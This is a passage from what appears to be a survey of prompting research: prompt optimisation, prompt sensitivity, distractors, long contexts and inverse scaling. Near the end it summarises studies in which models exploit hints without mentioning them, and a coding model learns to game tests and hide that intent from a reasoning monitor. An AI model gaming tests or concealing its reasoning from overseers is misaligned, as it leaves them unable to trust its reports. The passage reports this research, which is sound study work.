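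Wei and colleagues' finding that larger models benefit more also depends on the baseline. Ariel and colleagues tested it in eight series of models, each with several sizes. On competition mathematics, it held in seven series when the baseline used requested answers but only four when it used forced answers. On a benchmark of logic and language tasks, it held in six series with requested answers and all eight with forced ones. The question has become harder to settle for the best models because three leading developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their flagship models.

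### Few examples, many examples and wrong ones

Examples have also become less useful for some models. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) tested few-shot prompts for writing short programs and found average gains of more than ten points for GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, but small or negative gains for GPT-4o. Qwen2.5, which is newer than GPT-3.5, still gained a great deal, so age alone does not explain the difference. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that traditional examples with written reasoning gave little help to the open models of its time, and suggested that the models' own reasoning was already better than the reasoning in the examples.

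Part of the benefit of including examples in a prompt doesn't come from their answers. Sewon Min and colleagues found in 2022 that examples with wrong labels often did little harm. This fits the idea that examples are evidence about the task, since a wrongly labelled film review still shows what the labels look like and that the task is to classify reviews. But wrong answers must do harm in some tasks. If the examples are pairs of antonyms, for instance, shuffling the answers leaves no rule to infer.

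Examples can also teach a model something the experimenter did not intend. Ariel and colleagues put five GSM8K problems in the prompt, with their answers but no working. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points when the models had to answer at once, but fell by 5.7 points when they were free to answer at length. The examples had taught the models to be brief, and the share of long answers dropped from 44% to 4%. The loss of reasoning lowered accuracy more than the examples raised it.

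Longer context windows can hold far more examples than the 10 to 100 that usually fit in GPT-3's. In 2024, several groups, including Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, found that hundreds or thousands of examples can improve performance on difficult datasets. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) extended this to tasks that combine text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved log-linearly on nine of ten datasets, meaning that each doubling of the number of examples added about the same number of points. GPT-4o improved on most of the datasets, but less steadily. A test with five examples can therefore underestimate how well a model would do with five hundred, although both models are from 2024 and newer ones may need fewer.

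### Searching for a better prompt automatically

All of these prompts came from people, who try a handful of wordings at most. A prompt optimiser is a program that searches for better ones. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe one in which a language model reads records of failed attempts and rewrites the prompt. They count its cost in rollouts, where a rollout is one attempt at one question, including the scoring. GEPA works as follows:

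1. Split the training questions into a feedback set and a selection set. Put the original prompt in a pool and score it on every question in the selection set.
2. Choose a prompt from the pool.
3. Run the model with this prompt on a small batch from the feedback set. Keep its reasoning, its scores and any comments from the grader, such as error messages from a compiler.
4. Give the prompt and these records to a language model, and ask it to work out what went wrong and write a revised prompt. If the system uses several prompts, revise one of them at a time.
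5. Run the revised prompt on the same batch. If the average score does not improve, discard the revision. If it does, add it to the pool and score it on the whole selection set.
6. Return to step 2 until the budget of rollouts runs out, then output the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

An optimiser that always picks the prompt with the best average in step 2 tends to get stuck refining one idea. GEPA instead chooses among prompts that do best on at least one question. Suppose prompt A solves questions 1 and 3, prompt B solves only question 2, and prompt C solves only question 1. C never does better than A and sometimes does worse, so GEPA excludes it. A leads on two questions and B on one, so GEPA picks A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. B has a poor average, but it contains something useful for question 2 that A lacks. In a comparison on four tasks, this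 rule improved the average score by 12.4 points, while always picking the prompt with the best average improved it by 6.1.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. Both started from Qwen3 8B with the same simple prompts. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each task.

| Task | Original prompt | After GRPO | After GEPA | Rollouts for GEPA |
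|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

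The gains on HotpotQA were probably large partly because the original prompt was very bare. The system searches for documents twice, and the prompt for the second search contained only an instruction to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first result. In a parallel experiment with GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA turned this into detailed instructions to look for whatever the first search had missed. For example, if the summary gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region. A careful person could have written much of this. Changing the weights worked better than changing the prompt on AIME, where the task is already clear and the mathematics is hard.

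The comparison also used one small model from 2025 and a modest amount of reinforcement learning, whereas other projects use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. The optimised prompts also helped another model. GPT-4.1 Mini's average across the six tasks rose from 53.0 to 62.0 with the prompts GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, and to 65.2 with prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. This suggests that most of what GEPA found was about the tasks rather than the quirks of one model.

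The same search can find bad prompts. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the objective, GEPA produced a prompt with irrelevant trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. The prompt still contained the correct instructions, but it reduced GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. In most responses, the model copied the answer placeholder at the end instead of filling it in.

### Learning from a prompt and learning by training

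A user who wants a model to know new facts can put them in the prompt or fine-tune the model on them. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on the same facts, mostly using Gemini 1.5 Flash. One set of facts described invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The model learned the facts with the name first, then had to supply the name when given the description.

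The model answered almost every question correctly when the whole dataset was in its prompt, but almost none after ordinary fine-tuning, because it always chose names that had appeared as answers during training. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. A model trained on "B's mother is A" may be unable to name A's son, although it can do so easily when the sentence is in its prompt.

The prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning in simple comparisons that used invented words. Lampinen and colleagues also built a network of facts about imaginary categories, modelled on real animals and objects. Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals there, perhaps because other facts in the network supported the reversed ones. When the only fact about a category was which larger category it belonged to, the prompt was hardly better than fine-tuning. In long prompts, the facts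 began to interfere with one another, so for the largest datasets the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt.

They also reduced the gap by having a model read the training facts in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, which they added to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger dataset matched learning from the prompt on the celebrity test and beat it on many others. The model could therefore store the reversed facts in its weights, but fine-tuning on the original facts alone had not put them there. A failure after fine-tuning, like a failure under one prompt, is weak evidence that the model cannot do the task.

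Training works better than prompting when a model needs a skill that instructions do not bring out. *INSPIRE* (2026) tried to get models to judge mathematical statements by constructing concrete examples. A hint in the prompt made the model use more examples, but raised its F1 score, a measure of the accuracy of its judgements, by only 0.46 points, from 38.67. Training raised it by 7.24 points. The examples the model produced after the hint often would not settle the question.

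### Converting a better prompt into training compute

Ten points on one benchmark may be worth much more than ten points on another, and neither figure is easy to compare with the benefit of a larger training run. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches some score with a better prompt. Let C′ be the compute needed to train a model of the same kind that reaches this score without the better prompt. Then:

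$$\text{compute-equivalent gain}=\frac{C'}{C}$$

The 62-billion-parameter and 540-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, for example, were each trained on 780 billion tokens. The rule C = 6ND puts their training compute at about 2.9 × 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On GSM8K, the smaller model with chain of thought did better than the larger one without it. Matching the smaller model's score without chain of thought would therefore have taken at least about nine times as much compute. Using the same method, Davidson and colleagues estimated that few-shot prompting was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26 times on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, but only about 2 times on two other benchmarks.

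These figures are probably too high. The formula assumes that both models make the best possible use of their training compute, but the larger PaLM was trained on too little text for its size. With more text it would have scored higher, and the estimated gain from the prompt would have been smaller. Davidson and colleagues recognised this and made a second estimate for chain of thought, using a newer family of models at 52 billion parameters. On seven benchmarks the gain was between 1.2 and 2. Most of these benchmarks involved less mathematics than the first set, which would also have lowered the estimate.

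On an eighth benchmark, of algebra problems, the formula gave chain of thought a compute-equivalent gain of 0.05, as if using it were equivalent to discarding 95% of the training compute. This happened because the 175-billion-parameter model had scored lower than the 52-billion-parameter one, so the scores gave no sensible curve for estimating the gain. The formula gives too high a figure where extra compute barely helps. On one mathematics benchmark, it gave a gain of 1,200,000 for fine-tuning on mathematical text combined with a majority vote among many answers. A large compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean that the technique is very good or that training a larger model is a poor way to improve on that benchmark.

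The way the data were selected also favors high estimates. Davidson and colleagues took their data from papers that introduced the techniques, whose authors had reason to choose benchmarks where the techniques did well. Davidson and colleagues then generally kept the highest estimate for each benchmark. They also warn that the gain can change with model size, and that the gains from two techniques probably do not multiply.

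Some forecasts still rely on estimates of this kind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, grows more than tenfold a year. Citing Davidson and colleagues, it raises the figure to more than thirtyfold to include improvements made after pretraining. The extra factor of three is plausible only if developers keep finding new improvements. Chain-of-thought prompting cannot provide the same gain again in a model that already reasons without being asked, and forecasters who include gains from both the prompt and later training in reasoning may count part of the same gain twice.

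## Experiments that show how prompted models fail

To study how prompted models fail, researchers start with a prompt that works, change one thing and measure how much the model's score falls. Some changes, such as a typo or a new layout, leave the task the same. Others, such as an irrelevant fact or a very long document, make it harder. A failure that persists however the prompt is worded is better evidence of a limit than one that a new prompt can fix.

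### Formatting and paraphrase

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested formatting changes that should not matter, such as the capitalisation of a label, the punctuation after it or the spacing between parts of the prompt. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten formats at random and kept the examples and their order the same. With LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats.

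That was an extreme case. The median gap between the best and worst of the ten formats was 7.5 points. For GPT-3.5, a search of 320 formats found a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Even a seven-point gap can change which of two models looks better. When either the 13-billion or the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points in a different format.

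Paraphrasing the instructions has similar effects. For *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) collected about 5,000 paraphrases of task instructions and ran 20 models on 39 tasks, for 6.5 million test instances in total. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's average performance by 28% and raised that of a larger model in the same family by 46%. These are the most striking cases among roughly 200 paraphrases per task, and the study tried each paraphrase on only 100 examples, so chance probably exaggerates them. Still, the differences between paraphrases were statistically significant for 21 of the 25 tasks with automatically written paraphrases.

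Mizrahi and colleagues recommend testing many paraphrases of a prompt and summarizing the scores according to the purpose. A developer who can pick the wording for a product should compare models by their best prompts, while one who needs a model to handle whatever users type should compare average scores. The choice affected their results on one benchmark, where models built on LLaMA matched those built on T5, an older Google model, with the best prompts but did worse on average. The best prompt is more informative for estimating what a model can do, provided the researcher confirms its score on new questions.

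### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the measured sensitivity comes from how researchers mark answers. One common method compares the probabilities of the listed options, as Brown and colleagues did with GPT-3. Another looks for an exact string in the model's output. Either method can mark a right answer wrong when its form is unexpected. Sclar and colleagues mainly used the first method, and Mizrahi and colleagues used exact matching for many of their tasks.

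Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and had another language model judge whether each response matched the known answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also reports a range of 17 points under the judge, which is impossible for 12 scores with a standard deviation that small.) For the four open models, the average correlation between model rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 with probability scoring to 0.92 with the judge. On MATH, a rule-based marker that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's, so a language model is not essential for stable scoring.

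The argument is strong for averages but weaker for individual answers. Human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, this happened for 48%. The models always output their most probable next token, so random sampling did not cause the changes. The average can stay steady because a new template fixes some answers while breaking others, but that does not help a user who asks only one question. The templates were also clean paraphrases by GPT-4o, without the typos and stray punctuation of ordinary messages.

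### Vague prompts and specific ones

Performance sometimes varies between prompts because they don't describe the task. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared minimal prompts with detailed prompts that described the task and listed the possible answers. They tested ten prompts of each kind on models with up to 13 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, performance varied by 20 to 30% across the minimal prompts but only 2 to 3% across the detailed ones. The detailed prompts mainly made performance more consistent, and raised average accuracy by only about 3%.

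Clear instructions did not always help, and on a news classification task they lowered accuracy when answers were scored by probability. Including two examples of each class was the most consistent remedy, especially with instruction-tuned models. This fits the theory that a prompt is evidence about the task.

A much larger experiment found a similar benefit on open-ended requests, but it is harder to interpret. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the Bayesian theory, had a model write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, giving 132,000 prompts in total. A second model answered them and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100. Scores varied less between variants of an instruction when the instruction's average score was higher. The researchers call this a scaling law, although it doesn't involve model size or compute.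 Some of the relationship is probably automatic, because scores near the top of a bounded scale have little room to vary.

They then rewrote prompts to add technical terms and explicit directions. For coding requests, the standard deviation of the judge's scores fell from 13.0 to 7.7 and the mean rose from 77.2 to 83.2. For creative writing, the standard deviation fell from 9.1 to 4.3, but the mean dropped from 78.9 to 72.6. Medical answers also became more consistent but slightly worse. In one coding example, the original prompt asked for a function to sort a list, and the rewritten one specified the QuickSort algorithm. The new prompt therefore gets more consistent answers partly by asking for something narrower. That is useful when the user wants QuickSort, but it does not make the model more reliable on the original request.

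### Typos and newer models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, changing the prompts in four ways. They altered words with typos, odd spacing or missing small words; padded the prompt with stray characters; added material such as a persona or an emotional phrase; or had GPT-4o paraphrase the question. The table shows the fall in accuracy, in points, under the most harmful change of each kind.

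| Model | Altered words | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |

Altered words did the most harm to all three models. Paraphrases hardly affected two of them, which supports Hua and colleagues on that point. GPT-5 had little opportunity to reason, so it might do better at its normal setting. Newer models have replaced both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

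Small changes in average accuracy can hide larger changes in individual answers. To measure these, Romanou and colleagues split the variation in a model's results into two parts. If *p* is the share of wordings under which the model gets a given question right, and a bar means the average over questions, then:

$$\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})=\operatorname{Var}(p)+\overline{p\,(1-p)}$$

The first term on the right comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and the second comes from the wording. Two models can both score 80% for different reasons. One gets the same eight of ten questions right under every wording, so *p* is 1 or 0 and the second term is zero. The other gets every question right under eight of ten wordings, so *p* is always 0.8 and the first term is zero. The first model probably cannot answer the two questions it fails, while the second can answer all ten.

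By this measure, wording accounted for more than 25% of the variation in the two commercial models and about half in most of the open ones. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so any random variation between runs counts as an effect of wording. Chain-of-thought prompting made Opus 4.5 only slightly more robust, reducing its average loss under the most harmful word changes from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Correcting the typos before sending the prompt would be a more direct solution.

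*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes an October 2026 test of whether paraphrasing dilemmas affects models' choices, rather than their accuracy. In one dilemma, rain is falling on both an unframed watercolour and a dog in a waterproof coat. Across 262 paraphrased dilemmas, four models showed no statistically reliable change in how often they put the living subject first. Other rewordings might still have an effect, according to the paper.

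### Rewording clinical questions

Rewording is riskier in medicine, and harder to test fairly. Software that compares sentences rates "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as similar, but a model should respond to them differently. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) therefore filtered 2,000 rewordings of 200 medical questions, first with language models trained to check whether one sentence implies another and then with a clinician, and kept 1,761.

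The 16 open models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, making them far smaller than the leading commercial models. Some models with extra medical training were among the most stable, but such training did not reliably make a model less sensitive to wording. The models' confidence was only weakly related to whether their answers changed, so a user cannot rely on a confident answer to be stable.

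*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026), another clinical study, provides weaker evidence. It reports that accuracy fell from 98–99% to 94–95% when the structure of questions changed, but these figures match the paper's rate of valid responses, which is not the same as the rate of correct ones. The experiment also used only 100 samples for each kind of change and five old models.

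A user can check for instability without knowing the right answer. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Sanvito and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's sensitivity as how much its predictions change when a prompt is rephrased. High sensitivity is a sign that at least some of the answers are wrong, but low sensitivity does not guarantee that they are right.

### Why wording matters, and whether training can fix it

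Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical explanation. Inside a model, two prompts with the same meaning become two vectors, *h*₀ and *h*₁. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by its slope there, and gives this approximate limit on how far the log-probability of the right next token, *y*, can change:

$$\left|\log p(y\mid h_1)-\log p(y\mid h_0)\right|\;\lesssim\;\lVert\nabla_h \log p(y\mid h_0)\rVert\;\lVert h_1-h_0\rVert$$

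The change is small if the function is nearly flat or the vectors are close together. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the distance between the vectors grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the later ones. For comparison, Liu and Chu examined an image classifier, which mostly moved the vectors for images of the same class closer together. Typos moved the vectors further than paraphrases did, probably because a misspelt word is split into different tokens. This agrees with the larger losses from altered words in *Brittlebench*.

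The explanation is incomplete, because a high limit allows a large change but doesn't cause one, and the approximation is reliable only when the vectors are close. Liu and Chu also found that forcing the two vectors to match at one layer reduced the sensitivity, but giving the later layers more similar inputs should reduce it somewhat anyway. Their models had at most 4 billion parameters.

Developers can also train a model on many wordings of each task. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others from different kinds of task. Using only one wording per task in each training batch was the simplest approach and often the best. It raised the smaller Llama model's score with its worst prompts, measured by overlap with the reference answer, from 0.210 to 0.363. Still, every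 method they tried left a gap of 40 to 57% between the best and worst prompts.

Two more elaborate methods penalised the model for treating equivalent prompts differently. They reduced the differences they targeted during training, but mostly failed to do so on new tasks. When a batch mixed several wordings of one example, the wordings pushed 57 to 64% of the weights in conflicting directions. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, combined the updates in a way that resolves these conflicts, and nearly halved the variation on individual examples when all the weights were trained. The thesis also found that one wording was rarely the best or worst for every example. A user who finds the best prompt on average will therefore still get some questions wrong that another prompt would get right.

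### Irrelevant information

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models grade-school mathematics problems with an added sentence that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, someone picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy fell by up to 65% across the models tested, and by 17.5% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Adding eight solved versions of the same question to the prompt, without the distracting sentence, helped some models but not all.

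The researchers concluded that models turn statements into operations without understanding them. A milder explanation is that school problems rarely include useless numbers, so a model trained on them learns that every number probably matters. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) helps narrow down the cause by pairing each distracting clause with another that uses the same number in a context that suggests no calculation. Any difference in accuracy between the two must come from how the model interprets the clause. The paper also reports that adding harmless filler lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points for direct answers and 1.6 points with chain of thought, so a slightly longer problem is not much harder in itself.

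Distractors lower the accuracy of reasoning models, though less than that of standard models. *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on mathematics problems in Bangla. With five worked examples in the prompt, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 53.7% to 13.0% when distractors were added. Reasoning models lost 14 to 20 percentage points and wrote about five times as many tokens as standard ones. Distractors about a related person or object caused the most errors. *BanglaMATH* (2025) found that two distractors reduced the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%. Both tests may overstate the problem for English, which has far more training text.

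*Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, paid much more attention to distracting text when it got a problem wrong than when it got one right. This is a correlation, so the attention may be a symptom of confusion and not its cause. Freda Shi and colleagues found in 2023 that telling a model to ignore irrelevant information reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. If the user knows which text is irrelevant, deleting it is more reliable.

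### Long documents

Models can fail to use information in the middle of a long prompt. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. GPT-3.5 was right 75.8% of the time when the answer was in the first document, 53.8% when it was in the tenth and 63.2% when it was in the last. It was right 56.1% of the time with no documents at all, which is better than when the answer was in the tenth. Placing the question both before and after the documents made little difference on this task, although it nearly solved a simpler one that required only looking up a matching code.

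Later models could find an exact phrase almost anywhere in a long text, so researchers made the search harder. *NoLiMa* (2025) removed the words that the question and the relevant sentence had in common. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its context window. In another test, MRCR, the model must reproduce the response to one of several nearly identical requests in a long conversation. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on a version with eight such requests in a million tokens, compared with 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released months earlier.

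The usual remedy for users is to shorten the input, for example by searching for the relevant passages first. Text inside a document can also act as an instruction, because the model receives the document and the user's request as a single sequence of tokens.

### Many instructions and many turns

Models miss some instructions in a long list even when each one is trivial. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Daniel Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list. With 500 words on the list, the best model included 68% of them. Some reasoning models were nearly perfect with lists of up to 100 or more words and then declined, while weaker models declined much sooner.

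Small error rates also add up. A model that follows each instruction 99% of the time, independently, will follow all of a hundred instructions only 37% of the time. Rewording the prompt does little to fix this, but the user can divide the list among several requests, or have a program check the draft and return any missed instructions to the model. A model that fails with 500 instructions in one attempt may succeed this way, so the score measures its performance on one pass rather than its ability to write such a report.

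Users also tend to reveal what they want gradually. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues split instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one turn at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. When all the pieces came in a single message, the models reached about 95% of their original performance, so the split wording caused little of the drop. In the multi-turn conversations, the models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early, and kept building on that answer after the user had supplied the details.

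Laban and colleagues ran each conversation several times, which let them separate ability from reliability. Performance in the best runs fell by about 15%, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. Reasoning models did no better than others. Repeating all the earlier information in a final message recovered part of the loss. Starting a new conversation with the complete request works better, because it removes the model's own early mistakes from the prompt.

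### Confident errors

Models also give false answers to short, clear questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues (2025) trace these errors to pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, a model cannot infer facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they argue, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to say that it does not know, but most benchmarks give no credit for this. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

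They propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in the prompt and penalising wrong answers accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). A model with probability *p* of being right then expects to earn:

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering with 60% confidence would lower the score by 0.6 points on average.

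OpenAI's summary of the work compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered nearly everything, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model looks slightly better if judged by accuracy alone.

The same trade-off complicates tests of code. Models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested how often five models did this in April 2026. GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.5% of the requests and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 1.3%, so a model could invent fewer packages partly because it answered fewer requests.

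A prompt that invites the model to admit uncertainty can reduce confident errors, though the model then answers fewer questions. If the model never learned a fact, the user has to put the source in the prompt or let the model search for it.

### Reasoning that leaves out what mattered

A chain of thought can improve an answer without accurately explaining it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours a certain option. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

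Researchers trained a model in environments that rewarded it for choosing a wrong option whenever a hint pointed to it. The model learned to exploit the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Instead, it often made up a justification for the wrong option in its written reasoning.

Training can make such omissions more common. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks where it could cheat by making the tests pass without solving the problem. They penalised it when its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated often but no longer mentioned the intention, so anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked.

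Changing the prompt is a more dependable way to test what influenced an answer than asking the model to explain itself more fully, because the fuller explanation may be incomplete in the same way as the first. If removing a hint changes the answer, the hint mattered, whether or not it appeared in the reasoning.

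## Prompting failures in larger models and in everyday use

Most experiments on how prompted models fail compared models of about the same age, and researchers wrote nearly all the prompts. These experiments don't show whether a failure goes away in larger models, or whether it matters when ordinary people write the prompts. Some of these failures have disappeared in larger models and others have remained, and on a few tasks larger models do worse than smaller ones.

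### When larger models do worse

Lower loss usually brings better scores on other tasks, but in inverse scaling, performance on some task gets worse as the loss improves. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a contest to find examples, described in *Inverse Scaling*. They received 99 entries, tested them on models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, and gave prizes to 11.

In several of the winning tasks, the prompt conflicts with something the model learned in pretraining. Memo Trap asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to finish it with the familiar "fonder". In NeQA, the model must say what a beagle is not, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models guessed, while larger ones had learned to connect beagles with dogs but missed the "not", so they did worse than chance. McKenzie and colleagues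 call the easier question that these models answer instead a distractor task. If this explanation is right, a still larger model might manage the real task, and accuracy would rise again.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports this reversal on six of the 11 tasks, using the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance improved steadily with size on one task and kept getting worse on four. Adding a single solved example to the prompt made the results on those four flat or U-shaped, so the failures depended on the prompt as well as on size. Even with a U-shaped curve, the largest model was still no better than the smallest on several tasks.

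Later models have done much better. In one task, Modus Tollens, a model is given the statements "If John has a pet, then John has a dog" and "John doesn't have a dog", and must say whether it follows that John has no pet. In the contest, accuracy fell from near 100% for small models to near 0% for large ones. The right answer was always "yes", so the small models may have scored well only because they favoured that word. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reran nine of the tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, and all three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens. On most of the other tasks, accuracy stayed flat or rose as the models reasoned for longer, although the paper also introduced new tasks on which longer reasoning made them do worse.

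Extrapolating the downward curves of 2022 would have given wrong predictions for most of these tasks. Extrapolating upward curves can also fail. In the contest's Prompt Injection task, the model must repeat or capitalise some text without obeying an instruction hidden in it. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ FLOP and then got worse, apparently because better models were more likely to follow any instruction they encountered.

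*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) looked for inverse scaling in ordinary benchmarks and found that small models beat large ones on 115 of 1,485 questions. Asking for brief answers raised the large models' accuracy on those questions by 26 points, and Hakim concludes that their longer answers had introduced mistakes. This evidence is weak because Hakim picked the questions on which large models did badly. Some of those failures were probably flukes, and almost any change to the prompt would then have raised the score.

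*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) used step-by-step prompts to retest 375 cases in which a larger vision-language model had done worse than a smaller one. The larger model still did worse in 48.6% of the cases from one benchmark of image questions, but in only 7.6% of those from MMMU, a benchmark of university-level problems with images. The paper suggests that written reasoning helps more when the problem is hard to reason through than when the image is hard to read, but does not test this.

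### Sensitivity to wording

Larger models give better answers on average, but their answers can still vary just as much with the wording. For *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), Cao, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each everyday request in a set, then checked and revised the paraphrases by hand. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's responses with its own. Each score is the estimated percentage of these comparisons that the model would win. The best and worst columns show the average score across requests, using the best and worst wording of each.

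| Llama 2 chat model | Worst wording | Average | Best wording | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 5.4 | 19.5 | 43.5 | 13.3 |
| 13 billion | 4.8 | 24.0 | 52.1 | 16.3 |
| 70 billion | 9.4 | 29.2 | 54.9 | 15.6 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that larger models performed better but were no more robust. The slight rise in the standard deviation may not mean much, because scores near the bottom of a range have little room to vary. For scores from 0 to 100, the largest possible standard deviation is 39.6 when the average is 19.5 and 45.5 when the average is 29.2. This 15% rise is close to the 17% rise they measured between the smallest and largest models, so sensitivity hardly changed relative to the maximum possible.

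Avoiding known bad wordings would not help much either, because the three Llama models shared the same worst wording for only 2% of requests. Citing this study and others, Sadrieh concludes that scale and standard instruction tuning leave sensitivity to wording largely intact. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and in *Brittlebench*, paraphrases barely affected Claude Opus 4.5 or Llama 3.3 70B on average, at least on multiple-choice questions. These newer models were also trained differently, so scale alone may not explain why paraphrases affected them so little.

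### Gaps that close and gaps that widen

An average can improve with scale while some kinds of text fall further behind. To measure this, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, 85 on each of three collections of text. They divided the error on one group of texts by the error on a baseline group, and fitted a power law to the ratio:

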